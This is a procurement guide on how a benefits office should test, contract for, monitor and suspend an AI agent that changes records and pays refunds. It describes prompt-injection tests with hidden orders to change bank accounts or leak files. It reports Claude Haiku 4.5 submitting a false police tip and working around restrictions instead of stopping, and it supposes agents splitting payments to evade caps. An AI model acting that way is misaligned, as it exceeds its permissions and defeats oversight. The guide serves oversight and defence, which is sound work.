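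| Trials with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow in 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The agent's true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't prove it. The office needs ten times as many cases to support a rate ten times lower, so it can't establish very low error rates before the agent goes live.

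Requiring a perfect result would also reject some good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one serious error in 300 cases about 26% of the time. The past-case test therefore has 475 cases of each type. If the office runs 475 cases and allows one serious error, the same agent passes 92% of the time, while an agent with a 1% error rate passes only about 5% of the time.

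The formula works only if the trials are independent, so repeated runs of the same case don't count as additional trials. An agent that always fails on claimants with two surnames will pass five runs of 60 cases if none of the 60 has two surnames.

The trials must also be representative of the office's work. If a tenth of claimants send handwritten letters, a random sample of 300 cases will include about 30 handwritten ones. If the agent makes no serious errors in the sample, the upper bound on its serious error rate is about 10% for handwritten cases, compared with 1% for the whole caseload.

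The test result also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch only half of the serious errors and find none in 300 cases, the result supports a serious error rate below 2%.

### A copy of the real systems

The office next connects the agent to a copy of its record system, filled with invented claimants, and to a payment interface that records refunds without sending any. After each case, a program compares the whole database with what it should contain, because checking only the claimant's record would miss a change to someone else's.

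The buyer should test situations that could defeat the agent's limits. For example, the payment tool might time out after accepting a refund, and the agent might send it again. The agent might split a $900 payment into two of $450 to stay under its $500 limit. Two claimants might share a name and a date of birth.

Staff should also practise stopping the agent partway through a task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in incidents involving agents. In 60 of 695 cases, nobody could intervene in time, sometimes because the agent had acted faster than a person could react. In another 42, someone tried to intervene or take over but failed. A drill should therefore begin while a refund is pending. The office should then check whether anything else happened after the stop and whether staff could finish the case by hand.

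### Awkward and hostile inputs

An agent can mishandle personal information or stray from its task even when no one is attacking it. In Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox, a four-month trial by the government and Google, testers gave an agent personal information that a social assistance application didn't need. In a significant number of cases the agent entered some of it anyway, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks*. It also occasionally went to other websites because it mistook ordinary text for an instruction. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) also warn in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that agents can expose sensitive information in response to harmless requests. The office should put irrelevant medical details in some files and check whether the agent includes them in letters or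 forms.

To test for prompt injection, the testers write 20 hidden instructions, such as an order to change a bank account or to send another claimant's file. They hide each one in five places, including an uploaded letter, a photograph and the notes field of a record, and run every combination five times, for a total of 500 attempts. They should also test each letter without its hidden instruction, so that an agent can't pass by refusing to read letters. If the model obeys an instruction but the payment system blocks the refund, the agent passes, but the office should record the near miss because another instruction might trigger an action that nothing blocks.

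The 3/*n* formula doesn't apply to attacks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that during two public pilots of the British government's question-answering assistant, users made 508 attempts to trick it into inappropriate answers, and its safeguards stopped them all. The formula would put the success rate below 0.6%. But attackers don't choose their methods at random. They learn from failures and repeat whatever works, so if the next attempt succeeded, thousands of people could copy it.

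NIST recommends adaptive tests because new attacks can beat a system that resists the known ones. The three days of free attack therefore let testers change their methods after seeing how the agent responds.

### Staff take the actions

The agent now works on live cases but only proposes what to do. The office handles about 960 cases a week, so reaching 3,000 would take just over three weeks if the agent worked on every case, or about three months if it worked on a quarter of them.

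For the first 1,000 or so cases, caseworkers should decide before they see the agent's proposal. Otherwise the proposal may influence them, and the office will mistake their agreement for accuracy. A supervisor should settle the disagreements and check a random sample of the cases where the caseworker and the agent agreed, since both may be wrong. If two-fifths of the caseload is refunds, the 3,000 cases will include about 1,200 refunds. If the test finds no errors, it would support an error rate below 0.25% for refunds, a weaker bound than the 0.1% for all cases.

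For the remaining cases, caseworkers see each proposal and approve or reject it, as they would in normal use, so the office tests its staff's decisions as well as the agent.

### Does human approval catch mistakes?

Human reviewers often don't catch an AI system's mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in 2025 in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult questions. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had wrong suggestions, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

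Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

Suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 76%. But even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they rejected some correct suggestions. An approval step can therefore let errors through and create new ones. The experiment used multiple-choice questions about advice, so the rates may differ for staff who approve refunds.

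People may also get worse at reviewing an agent's requests the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee automation for long periods lose the attention and skills that oversight requires. They describe approval fatigue, in which users who get a stream of requests stop looking closely at what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify the same weakness.

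The approval screen can make human review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do. A caseworker who sees only "update record 4471?" can't tell what the update will change either. The screen should show the old entry, the new entry and the document that justifies the change.

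The office can measure all this by planting 60 realistic errors among the real proposals, preferably errors the agent made in earlier tests. Software stops a planted error from taking effect if someone approves it. Staff should know that the office is planting errors but not when, and managers shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone.

If staff catch 54 of the 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. If the agent gets 200 of 20,000 refunds wrong in a year, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors miss 20, while those who catch 40% miss 120. The test probably overstates the reviewers' usual catch rate, since they know errors have been planted and see more mistakes than usual. The office should therefore repeat it after a few months, including at the end of long shifts. It should also count how often staff reject correct proposals.

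If staff miss too many errors, the office can ask them to review fewer actions. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. That would help with fatigue, but an agent is a poor judge of its own uncertainty, so the office itself should choose which actions need approval, such as every change of bank account.

### Putting human control into the tender

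A bidder can't object to an approval test that it agreed to when it bid. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose turning principles such as human oversight into three kinds of tender clause: mandatory requirements, criteria for comparing bids, and conditions for acceptance. They warn that a control that exists on paper can be unusable because of a poor screen or time pressure. Their example clause would require the system to let a person override every recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision.

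For the benefits office, the clauses might read:

- **Mandatory requirement:** "The agent cannot change a bank account until a named caseworker approves the change. The system logs the proposal, the decision and the caseworker's name."
- **Evaluation criterion:** "Ten caseworkers will review the same 40 proposals on each bidder's approval screen. The office will award points for the share of wrong proposals they reject and the share of correct ones they approve."
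- **Acceptance condition:** "In ten drills, a caseworker with one hour's training stops the agent during a task. No further action takes effect more than one minute after the stop."

Abbasi and colleagues developed their scheme from earlier research and haven't tested it in a real purchase. It is still useful to a buyer because each clause describes something the buyer can observe.

### Limited live authority

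The agent starts sending money only at this stage. With refunds capped at $50 each and 50 a day, it can pay out at most $2,500 before someone checks. The payment system should enforce both caps. At that pace, 3,000 refunds take 60 working days, and one serious error among them would give an upper bound of about 0.16% on the rate of serious errors.

If the agent passes, the office should raise the cap to $500 in steps and check a new set of refunds at each one, because larger refunds may involve different rules and documents. The office should also start again if the vendor changes the model, so its testing rights need to last beyond acceptance.

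### What government pilots have and haven't shown

Several governments have published results from pilots in 2025 and 2026:

| Pilot | Design | Results | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, UK | Two public pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions | Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90% | Whether the assistant could act safely, because it only answered questions |
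| AI Agents Sandbox, Singapore | Four months of tests on three tasks, including social assistance applications | The agent guided applicants through a complex process | How often it would make mistakes with ordinary claimants |
| Caseworker chatbot, Los Angeles | 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers in six organizations, and a comparison group | About 65% of those with access used it, but use declined | Whether it made the work easier, because too few people took part |

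The most useful published testing methods come from GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service combined expert review with automated scoring and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than wrong. Incompleteness matters more for refunds than for general guidance, because an agent that completes half the steps may leave a claimant unpaid.

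The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the sandbox's outcomes without giving error rates. It recommends approving riskier actions in advance and reviewing reversible ones afterwards. The advice is sensible, but a buyer can't derive a pass mark from it.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, estimate that the Los Angeles chatbot improved accuracy by 40%. That estimate comes from the experiment with hypothetical questions, not from the 14 weeks of real work. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, which built the chatbot, although university researchers took part in the evaluation.

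Other figures measure activity more than quality. The US Social Security Administration said its phone bot handled nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News, but some of those callers may not have had their problems solved. None of these pilots gives a benefits office an error rate for an agent that changes records and pays money, so the office has to measure its own.

### Treating bidders equally

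The finalists need the same access to the test system and the same cases, time and payment. The office should publish the pass marks in the solicitation, and the people who score the results shouldn't know which agent produced them.

An existing supplier may already know the office's field names and habits. The office can reduce that advantage by giving every finalist the same documentation and a few practice cases. If it lets one vendor fix a fault and try again, it must offer the others the same chance.

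The office could choose its finalists using a method from the New Zealand government's *Lessons unlocked*, which describes comparing seven language models on shared criteria before testing two at length. The office can't lower the winner's pass marks after awarding the contract, because a losing bidder could argue that its agent would have met the lower marks.

### Offices with too few staff

The past-case test alone has 950 cases. If two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on every case, writing the answers takes more than 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The Open Contracting Partnership admits that some of its advice "might feel wildly impossible" to procurement staff.

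Offices could share this work, just as they could share an outside test. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments in the UK government's AI pilots were doing similar work separately, and that central support was useful for shared needs such as evaluation. A state could pay for a common set of cases, a mock record system and a library of poisoned letters.

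Ready-made test suites for benefits work now exist. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has 459 questions about US food benefits, and Vals AI keeps 230 of them for its published scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9% in October 2026. Letting the models ask follow-up questions raised the average score by about 24.5 points, so an office's own test should let the agent question the claimant. *HoosierHelp* (2026) covers a related task, referring people to social services that suit their circumstances.

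These suites can help a small office choose finalists, but they have limits as acceptance tests. The Vals AI score is the share of grading criteria that a model's answers meet, with about seven criteria per question. An answer could meet six of the seven and still leave out the deadline. An AI model grades the answers, and it agreed with human experts on only 80.6% of the criteria they both checked. The suite also doesn't score changes to records.

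Its most important finding for a city is that all the models struggled when the answer depended on state, county or local office procedures, so each office still needs to test some cases of its own. If an office can test only 100 local cases and finds no serious errors, it can support a claim that the serious error rate is below 3%. That is good enough for an agent that drafts replies for a caseworker to check, but not for one that sends refunds.

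## What rights to monitor, test and stop the agent should the contract secure?

The contract should let the benefits office see every action the agent takes, test the working product, hear about changes before they happen, and stop the agent without the vendor's help. The best existing model is GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause that the US General Services Administration (GSA) has required in its AI purchases since October 19, 2026. The clause covers most of these rights, but for several of them it only requires the vendor to make an effort, and the time limit for reporting a harmful change starts when the vendor notices the change.

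### A federal clause that covers agents

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its procurement regulations that applies to a whole class of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires GSA's contracting staff to use the deviation text until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. A city that wants these rights should copy the wording it likes, because the clause's number could later refer to different text.

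Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts, but only "with appropriate consideration", which usually means giving the vendor something in return. An office that leaves these rights out at signing may have to pay for them later.

The GSA clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agentic system or similar product, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies only if the model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

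GSA's AI acquisition policy doesn't normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its own internal systems. That exception could matter if the office hires a call centre that runs its own agent. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contracting officer can choose to include such tools, so a buyer should include them in writing.

The clause doesn't bind a city that runs its own purchase. But cities can buy information technology through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA planned to add the clause to it in November 2026. A city buying that way should check that the contract's definition of "Government" includes it. The definition in the March 2026 draft probably did, since it covered any body legally allowed to buy through GSA.

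GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026. The table compares the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause as described by Wiley, Will and the technology blogger Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

| Right | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's steps | The system must summarize its steps, its choice of model and its sources | Covers only what the system does and records; the vendor can use best efforts to build what is missing |
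| Government tests | The vendor must provide tools for testing the live system | The vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it, if it is material |
| Notice of violations | None, except for security incidents | Within 72 hours if the violation is material |
| Access to a replacement model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The same, with a weaker duty if another company retires the model |
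| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the performance problems | At any time |

US courts disagree on how much more "best efforts" requires than "reasonable efforts". Under either term, a vendor that tries and fails may not have broken the contract.

### Seeing what the agent did

For agentic systems, the clause requires a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, the model that handled each step, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. According to Zava, the government must be able to get the summary through a documented software interface, which includes an audit trail for administrators. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

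The duty's main weakness is that it covers only what the system records. A vendor that records little has little to hand over, and the compliance logs for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent once showed conversations but not individual actions. Even a complete summary, such as "Updated the claimant's payment details", may be too vague to help. To undo a mistake, a caseworker needs the time, the record number, the old and new bank accounts, the letter the agent relied on and the name of anyone who approved the change.

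Privacy rules can make a vendor's logs less useful too. The June draft called for audit logs that track the processing of data "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". That keeps claimants' details away from the vendor's staff, but it also means the logs can't show whose account the agent paid. The office therefore needs a second log under its own control. Its record and payment systems should log every request the agent makes, under an identity that only the agent uses. Staff can then compare the two logs, and any payment that appears in only one needs an explanation.

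Vendors objected to some of these duties. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argues that firms building on another company's model can't force that company to disclose intermediate steps. It also argues that logging every use is unworkable when a contractor's staff use AI as an ordinary office tool. The second point is fair for a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, but it is a poor reason not to log an agent that issues refunds. The vendor's own scaffold passes on every tool call, so it can record each one without help from the model's developer.

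### Testing the working system

The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, which could include wrong payments. Zava reports that the tests can cover the system as the vendor deployed and configured it for users, which is much better than testing the model alone.

Under the March draft, the government's test cases and methods also counted as government data, and the government didn't have to disclose them. The office should copy that term so that the vendor can't prepare its agent for the test.

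A right to run benchmarks on a live system suits a chatbot better than an agent, because a test refund moves real money, while a test question about benefit rules changes nothing. The vendor should therefore maintain a test copy with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent. Because the copy can differ from the live agent without anyone noticing, the government office also needs a few invented claimants in the live system, with bank accounts the office controls.

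A "best efforts" commitment to provide a working test copy is too weak, because the vendor controls its own scaffold and can promise the copy outright. If the vendor can't provide one before award, that failure is useful evidence about the product.

### Notice of changes and incidents

Under the final clause, the vendor has seven calendar days to report any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens the agent's safeguards or makes it less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found.

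The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. If the vendor took three weeks to notice a bad update and another week to report it, an agent handling 960 cases a week could handle about 3,840 in that time. If 1% of those cases had serious errors, about 38 claimants would suffer before the vendor told the office. A vendor that never tests for harmful changes might never identify one or have to report it.

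The March and June drafts also required 30 days' notice before certain planned changes, which in the June draft included adding, replacing or materially changing a model. This is the more valuable term for the office, because it lets the office test the new version before claimants depend on it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a contractor often doesn't know about a model change until the developer publishes release notes. It wanted contractors to be required only to make reasonable efforts.

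The problem behind the objection is real, but the vendor is better placed than the office to deal with it. The vendor can ask the developer for a version of the model that won't change, where one is available, and can test for unannounced changes. Suppose it runs 100 cases every night, drawn at random from a large private set. If the agent normally gets 95% right, it will fail 11 or more cases on about 1% of nights, or roughly four times a year. If a hidden change cuts the success rate to 85%, it will fail that many on about 90% of nights. The test would detect a large drop within a day or two, but it wouldn't detect a rare error rising from one case in 1,000 to two.

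The 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause. The June draft would have required notice of "any known non-adherence", however small. The vendors' association argued that this would send contracting officers too many trivial reports, and GSA narrowed the requirement. That change was reasonable, but a wrong refund may not violate the clause, in which case the deadline would not apply.

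Both drafts also required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours, give daily updates until they had resolved them, and preserve logs for 90 days. The drafts took their definition of an incident from federal information security law, which covers matters such as unauthorized access to data. It might not cover an agent's error, such as misreading a letter and paying the wrong person. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the June draft didn't define an AI incident separately, and vendors and buyers both want such a definition. The office should list the specific kinds of incident that count, starting with payments to the wrong person.

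### When the model retires

Before the vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side. The government gets at least 30 days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. A version numbered as minor can still behave very differently from the previous one, so the office should ask for 30 days in both cases.

Even 30 days isn't enough for the whole acceptance test. If the office had a fresh set of cases ready, it could finish the tests that use past cases, a copy of its systems and hostile inputs. But the two stages that use live cases take more than three months. The replacement should therefore start by only proposing actions, and regain its authority to act as it passes the later stages.

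The duty is weaker when another company controls the retirement date, as it usually does when a vendor rents its model. The vendor then has five business days to forward the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A vendor that took the full five business days to forward the notice would have left its customers 54 days. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to close on the same date, so some buyers could have lost their model and their testing software together.

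A contract between a city and a small vendor can't make a large developer keep a model running, but it can settle what happens if the replacement arrives late. The fairest term is that the agent goes back to only proposing actions until the office has tested the new model. That way, the vendor isn't in breach for something outside its control, and claimants don't have an untested agent handling their money.

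### The right to suspend

Suspension is the only right in the table that GSA strengthened without adding a qualification. The drafts let the government suspend the system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could lead to disputes over whether there is a performance issue and who decides when it has been resolved. The final clause allows suspension "at any time".

The office should be able to cut off the agent's access to the records and payment system without going through the vendor, because a legal right to suspend the agent doesn't by itself stop a refund that is already under way. If the office has to email the vendor and wait, the agent may keep working for hours. The office should also be able to suspend one job without the others. For example, it might stop refunds after a wrong payment but let the agent continue to answer questions.

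Stopping the agent also returns 960 cases a week to the staff. An office that has let its trained caseworkers go will hesitate to suspend it, and the agent could keep running longer than it should. The contract can help by requiring the vendor to immediately hand over a list of unfinished cases and the documents for each. It should also stop the vendor's fees during a suspension that is the vendor's fault. If the office suspends the agent for its own convenience, paying part of the fee is reasonable, because otherwise bidders will raise their prices to cover the risk.

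Ending a contract is slower than suspension, which prevents further harm while the two sides argue. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and a chance to fix the problem among the protections that the June draft gave contractors before a termination for cause. The final clause caps what the vendor owes for removing the product after such a termination at 25% of the affected order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. The March draft had no cap. The June draft left the percentage blank for the contracting officer to fill in, and the vendors' association said this made the risk impossible to price.

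### What vendors, campaigners and scholars wanted

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the first round of changes. In March, GSA sought a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on foreign AI. In June it limited the licence to the work in the contract and dropped the ban, but kept protections against control by foreign governments. It also changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within them, which fits because the clause covers data in much more detail than it covers an agent's actions.

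Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the vendors that still had major objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a gradual start and less paperwork. It also thought that passing the clause's duties on to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was unworkable.

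Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed, and the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is sensible for a benefits office, because if a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer never sees a claimant's file. The developer also can't retire the vendor's copy, so the vendor can reasonably promise more about changes to the model.

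The contractor's responsibility for other companies weakened with each version of the clause. In March the contractor was responsible for its AI provider's compliance. In June it had to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing the provider, and in the final clause it has to make best efforts to do so. The contractor can point to promises from its subcontractors and a record of what it tried. A federal agency with many suppliers may accept that, but a city should insist that one company be responsible for the whole agent, because the city has no contract with the other suppliers.

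Civil-liberties groups were mostly concerned with ideology. The June draft required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", including political neutrality, while the final clause calls for reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement but warned that officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF supports testing for bias but objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content" because the phrase could mean different things to different people.

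Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, considers the neutrality requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". But she welcomed a new definition that protects records of how the government uses a model, even when no single record reveals anything by itself. For example, one entry in an agent's logs shows a refund, but a year of entries could show which claims the office checks closely and which it lets through.

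This dispute shows why the city should define what it tests. A claimant or bidder can understand a measure such as "payments to the wrong person" and check the count, but a vendor can't know in advance whether it will pass a test of ideology.

### European and Australian clauses

The EU has model contractual clauses for AI, which a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. Buyers can choose to attach them to their main contract. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires automatic logs, lets the buyer audit the supplier and obliges the supplier to correct a system that doesn't comply. The supplier must also help explain individual decisions to the people they affect, such as a claimant who was refused a refund by the agent.

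These clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so the office would have to write its own terms on fees during a suspension. They also follow the structure of the EU's AI Act, which has no separate rules for agents. The GSA clause is more useful for replacement models, and the European text is more useful for audits and explanations.

The model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency cover records, audits and notice of incidents. Some clauses are optional, so two agencies could buy the same agent with different rights. An agency using them should decide which optional clauses it needs before it invites bids.

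### Logs as public records

In August 2026 the US National Archives issued guidance on AI audit trails as federal records. Federal agencies can destroy records only under an approved schedule that sets how long to keep each kind. If an agent's log is a record, a vendor's default setting that deletes logs after a month could cause the agency to breach its duties.

The GSA clause requires the vendor to permanently delete the government's data at the end of a contract, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that doesn't collect its logs first could lose the evidence of what the agent did. Federal records law doesn't apply to cities, but state records laws usually impose comparable duties.

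The office also has a practical reason to keep logs longer than the rules may require. The EU's AI Act generally sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A claimant may discover at a yearly review that the agent changed a record ten months earlier, and by then a log kept for only six months would be gone. Three years would be a safer minimum, or longer if a claimant can still appeal.

The logs contain bank details and medical letters, so the office should limit who can read them and record each time someone does. The vendor may need some of the information to repair faults, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the June draft could prevent a company from using automated error reports to fix its own product. The office could allow such use once the vendor has removed anything that identifies a claimant.

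### Rights that nobody uses

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published that October, describes this and other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

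The tip ended up marked as spam. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune in October 2026.

Anthropic built the model and ran it itself, so it had better access than any customer is likely to get. The benefits office can't assume that a right to see logs will be enough to catch an unwanted action quickly. A deadline that starts on discovery wouldn't have helped much either, because it doesn't limit how long discovery takes. The case comes from a developer's own use, not a public service, and an office that pays refunds would have bank records and complaints to alert it. Those signals are weakest when the agent wrongly refuses a claim or pays someone who keeps quiet.

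The office should therefore name one person to read a sample of cases each week and another to cover absences. The sample must include payments, refusals and cases the agent closed without acting. Anthropic's findings also suggest looking at blocked actions, such as a rejected $600 refund, because they may be the first sign that something has changed.

### Does monitoring come too late?

Monitoring can't protect the first people the agent harms, because it finds harm only after it has happened. If the agent sends a claimant's file to a stranger, logging the error doesn't undo the disclosure.

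But monitoring can limit how many more people are affected after them. Suppose the office checks a random quarter of all refunds soon after the agent issues them, and its checkers recognize every error they see. On average, the first wrong payment they catch will be the fourth the agent has made, whether errors are common or rare. With 20,000 refunds a year, the fourth wrong payment comes after about a week if the error rate is 1%, and after about ten weeks if it is 0.1%. If the office checks only a tenth of refunds, the first wrong payment it catches will be the tenth on average.

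By comparison, an error rate of 1% that went unnoticed for two months, like the false tip, would cause about 33 wrong payments.

Some monitoring can also catch errors before they cause harm. If the payment system holds each refund overnight, a program can check every one against the claimant's record, and staff can cancel the suspicious ones in the morning. A claimant whose bank details have changed could get a text at the old phone number before any money moves. This delays payment by a day or so, which most claimants can probably bear, though the office should let staff release an urgent payment at once.

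The office needs both a trial before launch and monitoring afterwards. A trial that finds no errors can still miss rare ones, and it provides no evidence about a model that the vendor installs six months later. Without a trial, claimants would be exposed to faults that invented cases could have revealed.

### Terms for the benefits office

The office could put the following terms in its solicitation. Zava recommends making the vendor demonstrate each right during the pilot, and the last column lists possible ways to do this.

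| Subject | Draft term | How the office checks it before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | "The vendor records every action the agent takes or attempts, with the time, the old and new entries, the documents it read and the name of any approver. The office can download the log at any time and owns it." | Staff trace ten test cases from the claimant's letter to the payment |
| Tests | "The office or its chosen tester may test the agent at any time, on a copy that matches the live version. The vendor may not keep the test cases or train on them." | The office runs 20 cases without the vendor's help |
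| Planned changes | "The vendor gives 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions. The change needs the office's written consent. The vendor may make urgent security fixes first and must report them within 24 hours." | The vendor sends a sample notice and opens the new version for testing |
| Hidden changes | "The vendor tests the agent every night and reports a result below the agreed level within 24 hours. The deadline starts when the test ends, even if nobody has read the result." | The office secretly weakens the test copy and waits for the report |
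| Incidents | "The vendor reports within 24 hours of the first alert or complaint any wrong payment, wrong change to a record, disclosure of a file or attempt to get around a limit." | The office plants one incident in the test copy |
| Affected claimants | "After an incident, the vendor helps the office find and correct every case with the same fault, back to the last test that the agent passed." | The vendor lists every test case that one version handled |
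| Retiring models | "The vendor forwards a retirement notice within two working days. If the office has less than 30 days to test the replacement, the agent may only propose actions until testing is complete." | The vendor gives the retirement date, if there is one, of every model it uses |
| Stopping | "The office may suspend the agent, or any of its jobs, at any time and without giving a reason. Fees stop while the vendor repairs its own fault." | A caseworker stops the agent during a refund |
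| Leaving | "The vendor hands over all logs and unfinished cases in a standard format before it deletes anything, then lists what it deleted." | The office opens a sample export in different software |

Some vendors will object to seeking consent before every change, since they may update their software every week for hundreds of customers. The office could exempt changes that don't affect what the agent reads, decides or does, such as a new colour on the approval screen. It shouldn't exempt changes to the agent's instructions, because one new sentence can alter thousands of decisions.

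A small vendor may also be unable to staff a 24-hour reporting line. The office could accept next-working-day reporting if it can stop the agent itself and the payment system limits what the agent can spend overnight. The office should make concessions like these before bidding opens and offer them to all bidders.

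## How should the demands rise with what the agent may do, and what would they cost?

The benefits office should demand more evidence as the agent gains the power to do harm that nobody can stop or reverse in time. On the assumptions below, the evidence would cost about $5,000 for an agent that only drafts replies and about $71,000 for one that also changes addresses and issues refunds. The larger sum is 12% of a three-year, $600,000 contract, and it would pay for itself by preventing a fairly small number of wrong refunds. Repeating the tests whenever the model changes is much harder to afford.

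### Proposals that tie evidence to risk

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output before using it. When nobody reviews the output, every error takes effect. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use, but they don't propose numbers. They also warn that people could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

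This argument depends on the reviewer catching the agent's mistakes, and the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment often accepted wrong suggestions. An office should therefore test its reviewers before it relaxes its demands on the agent.

TAIRC proposes a "minimum viable evidence package", the smallest set of connected records from which an independent reviewer could reconstruct the decision to buy. It covers the intended use, the exact system, the data and technical conditions the system depends on, its performance in the intended setting, the safeguards, and the buyer's rights after award. The agency writes the first file itself, describing the task, the people it could affect, the forbidden uses and the decisions that must stay with officials. Riskier uses need deeper evidence on each subject, but buyers shouldn't skip any subject, even for a low-risk tool.

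Kim and Kesari advise states to sort purchases by risk, as San José does. The city approves low-risk requests without a full review and saves the impact assessment, FactSheet and tests for high-risk systems. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) also reserves full reviews for medium-risk and high-risk systems. Kim and Kesari also want standard contract clauses and shorter contracts, because state AI contracts last seven years on average in the national dataset they used.

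Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Its capability sets the highest level of permission the company will consider. Reviewers then decide how much to allow, according to the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable. The permission levels are:

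- **A1:** The agent does a single task when a person asks.
- **A2:** It gives advice, and people take every action.
- **A3:** It acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** It pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- **A5:** It runs operations under policies that people set in advance.

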